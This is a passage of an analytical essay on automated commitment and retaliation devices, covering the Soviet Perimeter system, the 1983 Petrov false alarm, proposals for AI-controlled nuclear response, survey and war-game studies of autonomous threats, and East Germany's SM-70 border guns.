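Yarynich gave a different reason for building Perimeter, which was to guard against hasty decisions. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. This would work even if the enemy knew nothing about the system.

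Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could help. Suppose a leader assigns a value of 10 to retaliating after a real attack and −90 to starting a nuclear war by mistake. Without Perimeter, he thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that anyone will retaliate if he waits and the attack is real. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is real. The expected value of launching at once is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), and that of waiting is 0.1 × 10*p*, or *p*. He therefore does better by launching if *p* is above about 91 per cent.

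If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation to 90 per cent, waiting is worth 9*p*, and he launches at once only if he is more than about 99 per cent sure. He therefore waits if he is 95 per cent sure that a warning is real, whereas he would have launched if Perimeter did not exist.

This assumes that Perimeter never launches by mistake. Researchers at RAND list Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack among three main ways a nuclear war might start inadvertently. If a warning is as likely to be real as false, activating the system is better than waiting only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below about 9 per cent. If one warning in a hundred is real, that chance has to be below about one in 1,100. The leader therefore has good reason to leave the system off in peacetime, as most accounts say the Soviets did.

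A fully automatic Perimeter would have let the leader wait before an attack without giving up retaliation. But if he was alive and cut off after the explosions, he could not have countermanded the launch, even if he had discovered that they were an accident or wanted to negotiate, because the equipment cannot distinguish a dead leader from a broken communication line. If the decision were left to officers in the bunker, they could still hold back, but they would know less than he did.

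Yarynich's explanation also depends on the leader wanting revenge, since by the time Perimeter acts it is too late to deter the attack. A leader who saw no value in retaliating after his own death would have had no reason to launch early. Podvig thinks that Soviet forces, which existed to retaliate after an attack, were not under pressure to use their missiles before losing them. Perimeter may therefore have been less needed to prevent a hasty launch than Yarynich suggests, though knowing that such backup systems existed may have relieved some of the pressure.

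### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The Soviets did have to deal with uncertain warnings. On the night of 26 September 1983, their satellite warning system reported an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew at the satellite command centre checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but they could see no launch in the satellite's pictures. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that the Americans would not begin one with so few missiles. He also knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

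NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* gives the usual version of the story, in which Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war. Blair thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had reported an attack. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently gone up the chain automatically. He thinks senior commanders would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help, and at most would have issued the preliminary command and waited for explosions. Weiner believes another officer might have reported an attack, but that matters less if Podvig is right.

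Perimeter would not have launched that night even if the leadership had switched it on, because its sensors would have detected no explosions. The rejected version, as the 2001 chapter describes it, would have been more dangerous, because once activated it would have launched unless someone ordered it to stop.

The computer had applied its rule and reached the wrong answer. Petrov asked whether the report made sense, using knowledge that was not in the satellite data. Other Soviet officers showed the same scepticism in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the rest recognised the mistake. This is reassuring, but a ruler might also find it worrying, since officers this ready to question a false order may question a real one.

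The officers in Perimeter's bunker would have had much less information than Petrov did. By the time authority reached them, there would have been explosions, Moscow would have gone silent, and they would have had nobody senior to consult. They might still have spotted a faulty sensor. More importantly, they could have refused to launch, as some Soviet commanders had feared, because they saw no point in killing millions of people after the war was lost.

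### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own. New Russian and Chinese weapons were shortening the time a president would have to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. Under their proposal, the president would approve responses in advance. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces to carry one out.

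They also considered having the United States build forces better able to survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike, or put missiles close to its rivals so that those rivals would face the same pressure and agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that artificial intelligence had failed many times and said they cared less about which option Washington chose than about the shrinking time for decisions.

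Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, found "eerie similarities" between the proposal and the Soviet system. An important difference is that Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, which allows a leader to wait too, while the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It would therefore depend on the kind of data that was wrong in 1983. A president could in principle be able to override the system, but he would need time to discover the mistake and intervene, and the case for building it is that he would not have that time.

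In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the threat had not changed much. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but over a long flight it is slower, which gives the president more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast have threatened Washington for decades. American missile submarines at sea would survive an attack on the capital and could retaliate later.

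O'Brien's other main objection was that a computer would have trouble determining what was happening. An enemy would feed it false information before a war and destroy its sensors and communications once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, but O'Brien pointed out that a Go player can always see where the pieces are. He added that if the designers made the system cautious enough to ignore doubtful data, it would lose much of its advantage over people.

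He suggested cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, aerial refuelling for the president's aircraft and letters of last resort. Britain uses these letters, which are sealed instructions from the prime minister for submarine commanders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The leader decides in advance, as in the American proposal, but the commander can take his time and has to carry out the decision himself.

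Lowther and McGiffin objected that relying on forces able to survive a first strike would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans. But their own system could save those people only by deterring the attack. Deterrence seems a weak reason to automate the response when the submarines already make retaliation very likely.

### Pledges to keep people in control

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, by contrast, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty that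 has made no comparable pledge.

The American wording would seem to exclude a system like Lowther and McGiffin's, in which artificial intelligence would both assess the attack and order the response. It is less clear that such a pledge would exclude Perimeter, because if Podvig's account is correct, a person still has to give the final order. Russia could therefore probably make the promise without changing the system, but its silence leaves other governments uncertain. The existing promises are statements of policy, which a later government can withdraw. An outsider would also find it about as hard to verify that a person is in control as to verify that a machine has no override.

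Russian officials have talked about Perimeter more willingly than their Soviet predecessors did. The commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was in service. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of their main staff, gave an interview in 2018, and the Interfax report translated in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* carried the headline news that Russia had modernised the system. In 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however advanced it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). Russia's nuclear doctrine now allows it to respond to reliable data about a missile launch, before anything has exploded. Podvig thinks this may be partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, and that the basic procedures have probably not changed.

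In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, referred to Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. On 1 August, Trump said that he had responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev had not said what act would trigger the system, so Trump had no condition to comply with.

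## Two tests of automated threats: a survey experiment and a war game

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and Medvedev never said what would set it off, so neither case shows how people respond to an automatic threat they know about and understand. There are few other cases to study, so researchers have invented crises. Schwartz and Horowitz described one to British adults and to Members of Parliament (MPs) and asked what they would support. RAND ran another as a war game, in which people play governments and respond to each other's moves, and gave every side autonomous weapons.

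### An invasion of Estonia

The survey's scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the rest of NATO have promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia.

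Schwartz and Horowitz randomly gave respondents different versions of this threat. In one, Putin himself would make the final decision to launch the weapon. In another, a computer would make that decision, and Putin had announced that artificial intelligence would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version the system was already running.

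Respondents then estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support Britain helping to cross it. Schwartz and Horowitz had registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to find the automated threat more believable and to be more willing to back down. They also expected the threat to have drawbacks for Russia, by making people more afraid of accidents, more willing to spend money on defence and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

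Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that it is hard to say whether Putin is practising deterrence or compellence here. He wants to prevent an attack, but he also wants NATO to abandon a promise it has already given. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the scenario a fair test of their theory. Britain's promise to Estonia and its own nuclear weapons give respondents reasons to stand firm, while Russia's heavy losses in Ukraine suggest that its government will sacrifice a great deal to get its way.

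### What the public and the MPs answered

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that Putin controlled.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
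| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference (about 39 per cent for both) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the computer strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about Putin. Overall opinion changed less. Between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing the line, so a 12-point rise in the perceived chance of nuclear use reduced support by about five points at most. Schwartz and Horowitz think that many people felt bound by the promise to Estonia and that some suspected a bluff.

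The 2024 public survey dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. Respondents still thought nuclear use was more likely under the automated threat. Support for crossing the line was also lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

This result is slightly awkward for the theory. In the strike example, a ruler with an override always uses it, so subjects who know about the override have no more reason to fear his machine than to fear him. The 2024 respondents took the machine more seriously even though nobody had told them that Putin could not stop it. They may not have thought about an override, or they may have assumed the missile would launch before he could use one. Either way, a government might gain some credibility from automation without proving that it had given up control.

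The 2023 survey found no sign of the political backlash that Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted. Respondents were no more hostile to Russia and no keener on military spending when a computer controlled the weapons. Putin's ordinary threat already alarmed them so much that they could hardly react more strongly to an automated one. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, also compares the automated threat with a vaguer one that did not mention nuclear use, and finds that the automated threat increased support for military spending and reduced support for disarmament. The explicit nuclear threat therefore seems to account for most of the backlash, and automation seems to add little.

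### The risk of complying

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the public's fear of accidents could help Putin, because people who think a nuclear weapon might go off by mistake have another reason to back down. But the fear gives them that reason only if backing down makes the mistake less likely.

Someone who wants above all to avoid a nuclear strike should compare the chance of a strike if NATO crosses the line with the chance if it holds back. If she puts these at 40 per cent and 15 per cent with Putin in control (both numbers are invented), holding back reduces her risk by 25 percentage points. If we read the survey answers as probabilities and add the increases from 2023, the chances become about 52 per cent and 28 per cent, and holding back reduces her risk by 24 points. The machine therefore raises her risk in both cases without giving her any more reason to want NATO to hold back.

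Schwartz and Horowitz could reply that Russia would presumably turn the system off when the crisis ended, so giving way quickly would leave less time for an accident. The roulette wheel in Schelling's box works this way, spinning only until the Russians meet its owner's demands. But Putin promises only that Russia will not strike if NATO stays out of Estonia. If he leaves the computer running to guard his conquest, Britain will continue to face the risk of an accident even while it complies.

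The wording of the survey may also have exaggerated distrust of machines. Putin threatens to respond if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia, but the computer responds to any NATO missile launch it detects, or to the deployment of strike aircraft. A jet taking off from a base in Poland might count as deployment. Respondents who expected more accidents with the computer may have noticed that its trigger was broader.

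### Why the MPs backed away

Schwartz and Horowitz had only 117 MPs, so they showed each of them both versions of the threat, in random order. This makes a difference easier to detect in a small group, but it also helps respondents guess what the researchers are looking for. However, MPs who were trying to please the researchers would probably have called the automated threat more credible as well.

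The MPs thought Russia was about 39 per cent likely to use a nuclear weapon whether Putin or the computer was in charge, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the computer was in charge. In a sample of this size, that difference amounts to ten or eleven MPs.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. One is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for the computer, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a machine as they might with Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent even if he probably does not exist, because wrongly disbelieving would bring an infinite loss. An MP unsure about the computer might likewise back down, accepting a limited loss to avoid a possible catastrophe.

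This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't follow from the odds. For a single decision, an MP who thinks the true chance of a launch is equally likely to be 19 or 59 per cent faces the same risk as a colleague who is certain that it is 39 per cent. She has a reason to act differently only if she dislikes unknown odds for their own sake, as many people do. Pascal's argument would also apply to Putin. If nuclear war were infinitely bad, a 39 per cent chance of it would be a decisive reason to back down from him.

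Their other explanation is political. An MP who votes to abandon Estonia has to justify the decision to her constituents, and she may find this easier if she can point to an unprecedented computer system than if she has given in to yet another threat from Putin. Fearon's leaders tie their hands by making retreat politically damaging for themselves, whereas on this account automation makes it easier for the target to retreat. This could happen even if MPs thought automation made a launch no more likely, which is what they reported. The political explanation does not explain why members of the public, who have no voters to face, also became more opposed to crossing the line in 2023.

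The MPs may also have been thinking about what would happen after the first explosion. Schwartz and Horowitz asked them to estimate the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon. An MP could give the same estimate for both threats and still believe that Putin might stop after one weapon, whereas a computer might carry on. The survey didn't cover this, so the explanation is a guess.

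The result may also be partly luck. If automation made no difference to support, a gap this large would still appear about one time in fifty. The MPs answered questions about credibility, support and accidents. If automation affected none of their answers, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6 per cent. I don't dismiss the finding for this reason, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

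### What the survey took for granted

A government that wanted to use such a threat would first have to convince its opponents that the machine was real. Schwartz and Horowitz told survey respondents that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin's was. They did this to compare strong versions of both threats, and they accept that doubt about activation could weaken the effect. If respondents thought there was only a 50% chance that the system was running, and their reaction fell halfway between those to an automated and an ordinary threat, the 12-point increase would shrink to about six.

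Intelligence agencies might discover that Russia had switched a system on, but it would be much harder to establish that nobody in Moscow could switch it off. This is the hidden override problem with Kahn's machine. The survey therefore measures how people respond once the hardest part of the commitment has already succeeded.

The respondents were also the targets of a foreign threat, not a ruler's own subjects. Britain's government would make a single decision about whether to fight for an ally, whereas workers considering a strike each decide for the sake of their own wages and have to guess how many others will join. Workers have no constituents to appease, so the political explanation for the MPs' answers would not apply to them. Respondents were also not told that Russian officers might refuse to launch, so the experiment did not test the effect of doubts about obedience, which are among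 the main reasons a ruler might prefer machines to soldiers.

Answering a survey also differs from deciding in a crisis. An MP who thinks a nuclear strike would be ten times as bad as losing Estonia should back down whenever the chance of a strike is above 10 per cent. The average estimate of that chance was 39 per cent, yet some MPs still supported crossing the line. Perhaps they cared enormously about Estonia, or wrote down a number without fully imagining what it meant. With real missiles on alert, they might give way sooner or become angrier and more stubborn.

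Surveys of this kind still have some value, since leaders pay attention to public opinion. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it. But respondents read about one threat and answer questions about it, so they cannot make a threat, send a warning or misread what the other side does next.

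### A war game with machines on every side

War games allow for this kind of exchange. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, reports on a game about a future conflict in East Asia. China was the strongest power in the region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said her team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would make conflicts escalate at machine speed.

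The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, published an account of the game's main moves later that year:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the artificial intelligence that advised its commanders. The carrier was old-fashioned enough that this made little difference.
2. Japan and the United States held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously. China watched and did nothing.
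3. On the advice of its artificial intelligence, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths of the game.
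6. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

The American players said that if the game had continued they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

### Autonomy as a signal

According to RAND, players changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve and commitment. For example, Japan and the United States set the missile defences on their ships near the Senkakus to fully autonomous, so that an incoming missile would trigger them.

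This is a rather weak commitment. A captain can return the system to human control, so the setting binds him only until he changes it. The Chinese also cannot see the setting from outside, and would have to take their opponents' word for it. More fundamentally, Schelling's commitment devices are for threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, whereas any crew would want to shoot down a missile heading for their ship, and nobody doubted that the ships would defend themselves. China may have learned from the signal that the fleets were ready to fight, but the signal did not bind the fleets to do anything they would otherwise have avoided.

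An autonomous setting on an offensive weapon would bind a government more tightly, and governments may be reluctant to use one. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects that if China blockaded Taiwan, senior American policymakers would limit their use of autonomous weapons because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of seeing how advanced artificial intelligence works. These same features might also make the weapons frightening to an opponent.

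### Speed and misunderstanding

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. If weapons on both sides respond to each other within seconds, a small clash can in principle become a large one before either government knows about the first shot.

The moves described by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation don't illustrate this very clearly. Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that they had tolerated enough, which seems more like a loss of patience than a case of machines acting faster than governments could respond. The foundation puts more weight on two other causes. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that a computer had devised, and China could attack uncrewed ships and aircraft without considering it very serious.

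Both could cause trouble even if the machines were slow. A threat works only if the other side can tell what the threatener wants and how to avoid punishment. China's single destroyer conveyed neither, because its opponents did not recognise it as part of a coherent demand.

Machines may also misread people. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020), Burgess Laird, who contributed to the RAND study, gives a hypothetical example that did not come from the game. A government might reduce its attacks to show restraint or make room for talks. A person on the other side could recognise the gesture, but a weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond by attacking.

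If he is right, fast autonomous weapons may punish opponents who hold back as well as those who attack, which leaves them little reason for restraint. Laird adds that governments facing such weapons may want to strike first because they fear losing most of their forces before they have time to make a decision.

Designers could program a machine to recognise a ceasefire or a retreat, but they would have to list the signs in advance, and an enemy who knew the list could fake them. Faked signs can fool people too, though people can ask questions and change their minds.

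### Why crewed forces may deter better

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. For part of the game, nobody died. After China sank the uncrewed cargo ship, Japan and the United States hunted Chinese submarines, but they sank one only after China had also shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Wong recalled that the game was different after people died.

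A crew makes retaliation more likely, because a government is under much more pressure to respond when it loses sailors than when it loses only equipment. The crew can therefore deter an attacker even if it never fires. Suppose an attacker would gain 3 from destroying a ship and lose 10 if the government retaliated. He attacks if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 30 per cent. If he puts it at 60 per cent for a ship with a crew and 15 per cent for an identical ship without one, he will sink only the ship without a crew.

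By the same reasoning, crewed ships are dangerous. They deter an attacker because destroying one could start a war, so if deterrence fails, a war is more likely to follow. In the game, the crew of the Chinese submarine did not deter Japan and the United States from sinking it, and the fighting immediately became much worse. A single game with one sunken submarine cannot establish how often a crew would change the outcome. There was also no comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis without autonomous weapons.

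RAND also found that opponents and allies may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment to defend a region. This is compatible with the other finding. An American government could replace its sailors with machines and stay just as determined to defend Japan, and everyone might believe this, but China could still think it can destroy one or two of the machines without starting a war.

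Machines also don't necessarily make people more willing to go to war. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation at RAND's graduate school, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on whether Russians supported a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments influenced them most. The dissertation concerned the public's willingness to send machines, whereas the lower threshold in RAND's game concerned attacks on them.

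The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports a further trade-off in the war game, between caution and control over events. Japan and the United States mostly had humans make the decisions and exposed machines to attack instead of people. RAND considered this less escalatory, because people could intervene and losing a machine gave them less reason to retaliate. China left many decisions to artificial intelligence while its sailors remained at risk. This was more dangerous, but it let China decide when to escalate and left its opponents reacting.

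A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines at home would lose the protection that a human crew provides. A crowd that would hesitate to kill a conscript may be willing to burn a robot, and the ruler will find it harder to present the damage as an outrage that demands revenge. He could restore the deterrent by programming the robot to shoot anyone who attacks it. This would work only if the crowd believed the robot would shoot, and he would have to accept the deaths if they didn't believe it and attacked anyway.

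## The automatic guns on the East German border

From 1971 until the end of 1984, East Germany used a fragmentation mine called the SM-70 against its own citizens. Border troops mounted it on the fence along the frontier with West Germany, and it went off when somebody touched the fence and disturbed a wire. It contained no computer, but it was an autonomous enforcer because once the troops had armed it, nobody decided whether to fire at a particular person.

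East Germany fortified the border because its people kept leaving. About two and a half million fled west between 1949 and 1961, according to a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the MELA Project website (2019). The government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961. *Verwundet geborgen* (Schmole 2015), a study of wounded refugees, reports that East German engineers laid more than a million ground mines along the border between the two states over the next two decades.

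In October 1970 the commander of the border troops, Erich Peter, ordered trials of the SM-70 to begin on 1 January 1971. Seewald, in *Völkerrecht und DDR-Grenzregime* (2016), quotes an East German analysis from ten years later that called it the most effective barrier in peacetime. The analysis may have been right, but a device can stop escapes by frightening people away or by maiming those who try, and only the first is deterrence. Crews mounted the SM-70 so that its fragments flew into East German territory, according to an archive commentary on *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* (1976) from the Stasi-Mediathek (the Stasi was East Germany's secret police).

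The main death counts combine victims of SM-70s and ground mines. Criminal investigators attributed 33 deaths on the border between the two German states to these weapons. Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2017) cites that figure and found 327 victims of the border regime there in all. The number of wounded is much less certain. Experts usually estimate that guns and mines injured about 1,000 people. Schmole thinks at least 6,000 is more likely, but she calculated that by multiplying a rough average of 150 a year by forty years. One survivor, Holger Weck, told a court that he lay at the fence for an hour and a half after the devices wounded him.

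### A simple trigger

Kahn thought it would be impossible to write a useful, unambiguous list of everything a Doomsday Machine should punish. The offence was much easier to define for the SM-70, because anyone who reached the fence was very probably trying to escape. In 1952 East Germany had closed a five-kilometre zone along the border to everyone except residents with special passes, with a stricter 500-metre strip inside it. A ruler who wants a machine to punish strikes cannot use a restricted zone to isolate the offence in this way.

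Even this trigger was prone to error. Jochen Staadt, one of the Freie Universität researchers, says that wild animals and even the weather often set off mines in the border strip. A deer could also set off a wire on a fence. Mine accidents also killed five border soldiers, according to *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang", 2023). Such errors did little to weaken the threat, because an East German who obeyed the law and stayed away from the border was in no danger from the fence.

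The device also could not recognise someone who was ready to give up. In July 1976 Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, argued that the SM-70 went further than the guards' orders to shoot, because it gave its victim no chance to break off the attempt, as a patrol might. An order of October 1961, quoted in *Victims of the Wall*, allowed guards to shoot at people who ignored a command to stop or kept running after a warning shot, if there was no other way to arrest them. Because the SM-70 gave no command, a refugee could not save himself by putting up his hands, as he could under that order.

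### Guards who could miss

A guard who saw someone running for the fence could aim to miss or hesitate until it was too late. In 1962 Willy Brandt, then mayor of West Berlin, publicly urged the guards to shoot past their targets. East Germany gave medals and money to guards who prevented an escape, and the Stasi vetted the guards and watched them through informers. Nobody knows how many took Brandt's advice, since a deliberate miss looks like poor aim.

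Some guards themselves tried to escape. Freie Universität Berlin counts 24 deserters from the border forces who died, some by gunfire and others by mines, drowning or suicide. Deserters shot nine fellow guards. Like tripwires, guards could also fire on the wrong person, and they killed eight colleagues whom they mistook for refugees.

On 24 July 1976, guards used their judgement and treated three groups of Westerners who had crossed the border differently. They shot and arrested Willi Bubbers, who had walked across from a main road. East German officials said he had ignored warnings and shouted abuse. An officer arrested two men and a six-year-old boy at gunpoint after they strayed over while watching a work crew, but the guards sent them home that evening. When another man got his car stuck, the border troops pulled it out with a tractor, and its owner later got it back for a fee of 163.45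 marks.

Schmole also tells of a young woman, Sieglinde B., who lost her lower leg to a ground mine in 1973. Her fiancé lifted her over the last fence, and a guard shot him dead as he climbed after her. She heard no warning. The others left a soldier of about 19 to watch her, and he stroked the hair out of her face and wept. He and the man who fired guarded the same fence, and a refugee could not know which of them he would meet.

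East Germany's leaders had shown that they were prepared to have refugees shot, so they did not need the SM-70 to prove their resolve. It was more useful because soldiers might not obey orders to shoot, and because it could guard a stretch of fence when no patrol was near.

### A threat the state denied

East Germany publicly denied that the SM-70 existed, which should have made it useless as a deterrent. It also tried to hide the victims. Troops moved wounded refugees out of view of the West, sometimes under cover of smoke, before getting them treated. In 1980 the Stasi in the Gera district barred people with such wounds from emigrating. One of its officers had earlier warned that visible injuries could become propaganda in the West.

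At home the Stasi wanted people to fear the border. On some stretches with no mines, its men set off practice explosives and cried for help, and an ambulance drove to the border and back, all to make people in nearby towns think the ground was mined. This could deter people without killing anyone, but it would have convinced nobody if there had been no real mines elsewhere.

News of the SM-70 got out anyway. In the early 1970s, West Germans could see troops fitting mines along a nine-kilometre stretch in Upper Franconia. Hertle's *The Fall of the Wall* (2001) reproduces the record of a 1989 meeting at which the East German leader Egon Krenz admitted that his people watched Western television for many hours every evening. The official denial probably fooled few East Germans, but it still allowed diplomats to avoid an awkward subject.

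Michael Gartenschläger set out to disprove the denial. He had spent ten years in an East German prison before West Germany bought his freedom in 1971. One night in March 1976 he set off an SM-70 from a safe distance, and no one on either side noticed for days. He came back two nights later and took one away. On 30 April he returned for another, and a Stasi squad shot him dead. The device he took could neither prevent nor signal its own removal, so the state had to send armed men to protect the others.

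### Taking down 60,000 devices

On 5 October 1983, Erich Honecker, the leader of the ruling Socialist Unity Party, announced that East Germany would dismantle its roughly 60,000 SM-70s. The border troops removed the last of them by 31 December 1984 and cleared the ground mines by July 1985.

Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Wall, attributes the decision to a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons, which was due to become binding on East Germany on 2 December 1983. One of its protocols prohibited using mines, booby traps and similar devices against civilians. The convention explains both the timing of the announcement and the removal of the ground mines.

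The law alone seems unlikely to have persuaded Honecker to remove the guns. Hertle points out that East Germany had repeatedly signed agreements promising freedom to travel without applying them at home. It also left some SM-70s in place for about a year after the convention took effect. Its lawyers could even have argued that a treaty on the conduct of war did not cover a border in peacetime. West German officials had themselves concluded in 1976 that an older declaration on bullets bound its parties only in war.

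The other explanation is money. On 29 June 1983, fourteen weeks before Honecker's announcement, the West German government agreed to guarantee a bank loan of one billion marks to East Germany. Hertle says this loan and another in 1984 helped make up for declining Soviet support and preserve the country's credit. According to Chronik der Mauer, no formal deal linked the first loan to humanitarian concessions, but there were verbal agreements. Legal emigration rose from 7,729 people in 1983 to 34,982 in 1984, and East Germany doubled the number of political prisoners it released to the West in return for payment.

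The West German minister Philipp Jenninger announced the second loan, of 950 million marks, in July 1984. In the statement published as *Billion Mark Loans and Humanitarian Concessions* (1984), he described the policy as "trust in return for trust", said it was not an ordinary business transaction, and called the East German concessions sovereign decisions. Neither side had much reason to put a price in writing, since Honecker would have been selling his border defences and the West German government would have been paying him to stop maiming Germans. So the lack of a formal link is weak evidence that there was no bargain.

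The most plausible account combines the two explanations. East Germany needed West German credit in 1983 and had reason to offer a visible concession, while the convention gave Honecker a respectable way to make one. But no document in the evidence described here links the SM-70s to the loan, and the known concessions mostly concerned travel, emigration and prisoners.

If Honecker did trade the SM-70s, he could do so only because he was able to remove them. The removal took almost fifteen months, which was fast enough for loan negotiations but too slow to help a refugee who had already touched the wire. The SM-70 therefore committed East Germany to harming that refugee, but not to keeping the border as it was.

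The state also had a replacement ready. Chronik der Mauer describes a new signal fence with sixteen wires on the eastern side and more along the top. Breaking a wire, or touching two at once, set off an alarm in the border troops' command post. Earlier signal fences had sounded the alarm on the spot, which gave refugees some chance to turn back. The new fence was silent, so guards could seal off the area before a refugee knew they were coming. A wire still detected the refugee, but border troops now decided how to respond.

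### The night of 9 November 1989

Six years after Honecker's announcement, his successors lost control of the border in one evening. More than a million people had joined demonstrations in a single week, and tens of thousands were leaving through Czechoslovakia. The government drafted new travel rules to relieve the pressure. East Germans would still have to apply for permission to leave, and most, who had no passport, would have to wait at least four weeks longer for a visa. The officials who wrote the rules planned to announce them at 4 a.m. on 10 November, after instructing the border posts.

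Krenz, who had replaced Honecker in October, instead gave the draft to Günter Schabowski, the party's spokesman, to read at a press conference that evening. Schabowski had not been present when the leadership discussed it. When journalists asked when the rules would take effect, he looked at his papers and said they applied immediately. Western news agencies reported that the border was open. Later that evening, West German television announced that the gates in the Wall were wide open, then showed live pictures in which the border was still closed.

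Crowds went to the border to see for themselves. According to Hertle, the guards had received neither an explanation nor new orders. They rang their superiors but got only deputies, who could not reach anyone higher because a meeting of the party's Central Committee had overrun. At the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, where the crowd was largest, the guards first told people to come back the next day. They then allowed some through to "let off steam", stamping their identity cards as invalid, which stripped these people of their citizenship without their knowledge. Those still waiting saw others cross and pressed harder.

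At 11.30 p.m., passport officers and soldiers at Bornholmer Strasse, fearing for their lives, decided on their own to stop all checks and raised the barriers. Most other crossings in the inner city had opened by midnight. Harald Jäger, who was in charge of passport control at Bornholmer Strasse, put the time at 11.20 in an interview with The Local. He had about thirty guards, and The Independent puts the crowd at more than 20,000.

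Accounts differ over whether Jäger disobeyed. KERA News (2014) says that he defied his superiors, while ABC News' *The Man Who Opened the Berlin Wall* (2009) says he asked them for guidance and realised that none was coming. Both can be true, because his standing orders did not allow him to let thousands of people through without papers, and nobody gave him a new order that fitted the situation. In The Local's *The guard who opened the Berlin Wall* (2014), he claims credit only for the lack of bloodshed.

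### What a machine would have done at the gate

If an automatic gun had guarded the crossing, programmed to fire at anyone who went through without a visa, it would have fired on the crowd under either the old rules or the new ones. The new rules required people to apply for a visa, and the offices had not yet begun to accept applications, so nobody in the crowd would have had one.

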